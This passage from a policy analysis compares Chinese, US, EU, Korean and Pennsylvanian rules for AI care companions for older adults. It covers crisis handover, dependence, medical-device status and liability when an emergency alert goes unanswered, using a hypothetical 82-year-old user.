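| Scope | Any human-like AI that interacts emotionally (2) | Only continuous emotional interaction, excluding customer service, work assistants and similar tools (2) |
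| Detecting dependence | Assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in extreme cases (11) | Be able to warn of overdependence (10) and identify safety risks (13) |
| Stated intention to commit suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact (11) | The provider gives help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact, with no human takeover (13) |
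| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned, along with other people who have a specific relationship with the user (13) | No ban for older users (15), but a ban on virtual relatives for minors (14) |
| Danger to an older user's health or property | Notify the emergency contact and offer psychological or emergency help (13) | No separate rule for older users, but a duty covering extreme situations at any age (13) |
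| Reminder that it is an AI | At first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence (16) | A general duty to alert users, with extra reminders on signs of dependence (18) |
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to pause (17) | Remind the user to watch the time (18) |
| Leaving a conversation | Easy exit from emotional companionship services (18) | Easy exit from every service covered, with voice control named as one method (19) |
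| Loss of service | Advance notice or a public statement, including for withdrawn features and technical failures (19) | Advance notice when the service ends, or a prompt announcement if that is impossible (20) |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for any interaction data (15) | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information (16) |
| Penalties | Warnings, correction orders and suspension (29) | The same kinds of order, plus fines (30) |

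The version that became law is stronger in some respects. It extends the duty to contact somebody in a financial emergency to adults of all ages, and it adds fines. But it drops the rule on outages, which are the event most likely to leave Edith without reminders on an ordinary day.

The change on relatives matters most for people with dementia. The draft would have prohibited a service that spoke to an older woman in her grandson's voice, as the Livana trial in France does. It might also have covered an invented grandchild like Hyodol, depending on how regulators read "relatives". The final text leaves both possible for adults, although the provider must still take effective steps to make users aware that they are talking to an AI. Geopolitechs interprets the deletion as a move towards flexibility. Still, the regulators could have allowed supervised uses like the French one and kept the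 ban for people living alone.

China is also drafting rules on digital humans, which would require a person's separate consent before anyone used their sensitive personal information to build one, according to the law firm Han Kun. If a companion spoke to a woman in her grandson's voice, this requirement would protect the grandson but not her.

### Whether a human should take over

The draft's provision for human takeover has an obvious appeal. If Edith says she intends to take all her tablets tonight, a trained person could recognise if she was quoting a television play. If she meant it, they could ask where the tablets were and stay with her until help came.

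*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that the user may have thought the conversation was private, and a stranger suddenly appearing in it could make the crisis worse. This could be worse still with a robot, since a new voice coming from the lamp at two in the morning might terrify someone who was already confused. Users who knew this could happen might also stop mentioning suicide.

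The objection is strongest when an operator takes over without warning. Edith could agree when she enrols that an operator may join in an emergency, and the companion could tell her before connecting one. If she refused, the companion could still give her the crisis number and alert her emergency contact. Nobody has compared these approaches in a trial with older users, so the case for a gentler handover rests on common sense.

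Human takeover is also expensive because providers need qualified staff on duty at all hours. Singer and Sheehan call the requirement logistically complicated, and the final Measures no longer contain it.

American law relies more on referrals and the threat of legal action. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that providers facing liability for any conversation later linked to harm will respond bluntly, by pushing the 988 number whether or not anyone mentioned suicide, or by ending the conversation. Either response could increase a user's distress and stop her from confiding. This is a fair criticism of badly designed liability, but if liability were removed altogether, providers would have less reason to fix a detector that misses real crises. A court could instead ask whether the provider's response was reasonable, which is close to the standard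 New York already sets for detection.

### When coaching becomes medical treatment

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also generally does not enforce its device rules against low-risk wellness products, including some that promote healthy habits known to reduce the risk of a chronic illness.

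Three remarks by Edith's companion show roughly where a companion becomes a medical device. "Shall we do your chair exercises?" is wellness coaching. "It's eight o'clock, time for your heart tablet" repeats her doctor's instruction, and a simple reminder like that is unlikely to need FDA clearance. But "You've been dizzy, so take half a tablet today" is a treatment decision, and a companion designed to give such advice would probably be a medical device.

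Intuition Robotics describes ElliQ as a consumer product, but that disclaimer doesn't settle whether it is a medical device, because the FDA can also consider its design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Detecting health problems is the most likely way for a companion to become a medical device. A companion that tells a daughter "your mother hasn't spoken today" reports a fact, but if its maker advertised it as detecting strokes from slurred speech, the maker would be making a diagnostic claim, much as Google does for its watch's loss-of-pulse detection.

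The European Union's definition of a medical device is somewhat wider, because it expressly includes monitoring and predicting disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs assessment by an outside body before it can be sold. British rules also depend on the maker's intended medical purpose, but they derive from older European law and place some software in a lower risk class. In Europe, a weekly summary of Edith's mood might therefore count as wellness information if her daughter reads it out of interest, but as a medical device if the maker promotes it to doctors for monitoring depression.

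Illinois has banned AI from direct therapeutic communication with clients in therapy settings, according to Manatt. Nevada and Utah also regulate chatbots in mental health services. The Illinois law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health, but it exempts peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

If Edith lived in Illinois, her companion could presumably still ask about her late husband and listen to the answer. Offering her a six-week course for depression that used psychotherapy techniques would carry more legal risk. The voice assistant ARC, which offers mental health check-ins and techniques from established therapies, shows how easily a wellness product can come close to providing therapy. A strict reading of the Illinois law could deprive people of useful exercises, while a loose one would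 allow companies to offer therapy under another name.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. The Act's preamble adds that providers should take account of age and disability if they intend the system for vulnerable groups. Edith may find a lamp-like robot obviously artificial now but not if she develops dementia, and a notice she saw when she first switched it on wouldn't help her then.

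The Act also prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability in a way that materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that used Edith's loneliness to sell her expensive supplements could break this rule, but one that became her favourite company probably wouldn't, because a regulator would have to show both the distortion and actual or likely harm.

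High-risk systems will face stricter duties, including risk management and human oversight, but these aren't yet in force. A companion can be high-risk for several reasons, such as being a medical device that needs outside assessment or inferring emotions from biometric data, which includes the sound of a voice. Inferring from Edith's tone that she is sad probably counts as emotion recognition under the Act, but concluding it because she says so doesn't. Software that prioritises the dispatch of emergency services is also high-risk, which could affect the response centre that handles her alerts.

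Some members of the European Parliament want to make AI companions a separate high-risk category, according to Han Kun. Regulators have also acted under other laws. Italy's data protection authority, for example, has fined Replika 5 million euros.

South Korea, where many of these devices are used, has its own AI Basic Act, which since January 2026 has required companies to inform users in advance when a product relies on generative AI. This notice helps a new Hyodol user on her first day, but she won't learn from it who will answer if she calls for help.

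### Pennsylvania's advice to care workers

The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions* is guidance for professionals who serve older adults, including staff at area agencies on aging and managed-care organisations. It advises them to bring up AI companions during care planning, in an open and non-judgemental way. They might ask Edith what she thinks a bot should be used for, how she believes it works and what she would rather tell it than a person.

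The guidance suggests classes at senior centres where people try a companion together. In one exercise, participants ask the same question in two slightly different ways and discuss why the answers differ. This is a good way to show that a fluent answer can be wrong. Staff should also explain that companions are not human and that their designers built them to engage and validate users.

Its list of warning signs includes withdrawal from friends, loss of interest in hobbies and preferring AI to people. Other signs concern money, such as large cash withdrawals, gift cards, or excitement about a new "relationship" that the family knows nothing about. Financial exploitation is now the most common type of alleged abuse reported to the state's protective services for older adults, and the guidance estimates that victims or others report only one case in ten. Many people who have no problem with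 a companion will show some of these signs, since the list includes loneliness, the usual reason for getting one. A change in Edith's behavior since the companion arrived would be more informative.

Agencies should have protocols for referring worrying cases, informing families and recommending a talk with the person's doctor. These protocols give a job to a person who knows Edith, which the companion laws of New York and California don't. Staff should normally ask her before they tell her family, though. The document is advice rather than law, and concentrates on dependence and scams. An agency could follow all of it and still have nobody to answer an alert at night.

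### Falls, tablets and confusion

The companion laws don't match the emergencies Edith is likely to have. The table shows what each law would require if the companion detected one.

| What happens | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | China, Interim Measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edith says she wants to die | Refer her to a crisis service | Refer her to a crisis service | Comfort her and encourage her to seek help; if she clearly intends to act, also contact her emergency contact |
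| She says she has fallen and can't get up | Nothing | Nothing | Probably help and contact her emergency contact |
| She misses her heart tablets for three days | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing specific, unless her life is clearly in danger |
| She suddenly becomes confused | Nothing | Nothing | Unclear, unless her life is clearly in danger |
| Her emergency contact doesn't answer | Nothing | Nothing | No second step |

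Legislators wrote these laws after deaths and lawsuits involving general chatbots, which explains the emphasis on suicide. People who type to a chatbot on a phone are less likely than care companion users to rely on it to notice a fall. For an 82-year-old woman with a heart condition, a fall or a missed dose is a more predictable danger than suicide.

Copying the suicide rule for every danger would create problems. A law requiring every companion to detect falls would force makers to install radar or cameras that some users don't want, and an alert for every missed tablet would overwhelm carers. A narrower rule could avoid these problems by applying only to functions a provider offers. A company that advertises medicine reminders would have to tell Edith what happens when she ignores one, and one that offers emergency alerts would have to state who receives them and at what hours.

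China's law comes closest of the three to setting a response time, but its word "promptly" applies only to contacting somebody, so a text message sent immediately to a sleeping daughter might satisfy it. South Korea's guide for its emergency-safety service is more useful because it sets out who must ring whom, both by day and at night. But it governs one public service and doesn't bind the makers of companions in general.

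### Who is liable for an unanswered alert

Suppose Edith falls at 2 a.m. and tells her AI companion. It messages her daughter, who is asleep and doesn't see the message until seven. By then Edith has been on the kitchen floor without help for five hours and has kidney damage.

She would have no claim under New York's Article 47, which covers suicide and self-harm and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. California's SB 243 lets injured people sue, but only over violations of that law, which doesn't mention falls. In either state she would have to sue under ordinary law, such as negligence, breach of contract or product liability.

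Much would then depend on what the provider had promised. American courts generally expect anyone who undertakes to protect another person to do so with reasonable care. A company that sold Edith "help at any hour" but employed nobody at night would be in a weak position. ElliQ's maker is more careful. According to Hoodline, its website warns that the robot doesn't summon emergency services automatically and instead prompts users to contact carers or other trusted people. This warning is honest and probably reduces the company's liability, but it creates an awkward incentive, because companies may be able to lower their legal risk by promising less.

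Product liability might help if the design was at fault, for example if the companion never checked whether anyone had read its message. In a Florida case against Character.AI, a federal court let a claim about the app's design proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's output as automatically protected speech, according to Han Kun. The parties later settled, so there was no final ruling on liability. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly treat software as a product. These rules would help less if a human operator ignored the alarm.

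Several organisations may share the blame. One company supplies the language model, another builds the robot, a public agency distributes it to users and a contractor may staff the response centre. Dong and Wang propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Han Kun says two questions remain unresolved in China: who is responsible when a robot's own decision causes harm, and how to divide decisions between people and machines in care.

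A public agency doesn't have to wait for legislators to settle this, because its contract with the maker can make an escalation ladder binding and specify who compensates Edith if the ladder fails. The maker may charge more for accepting those terms, which would give the agency a better idea of what a companion that can call for help costs.
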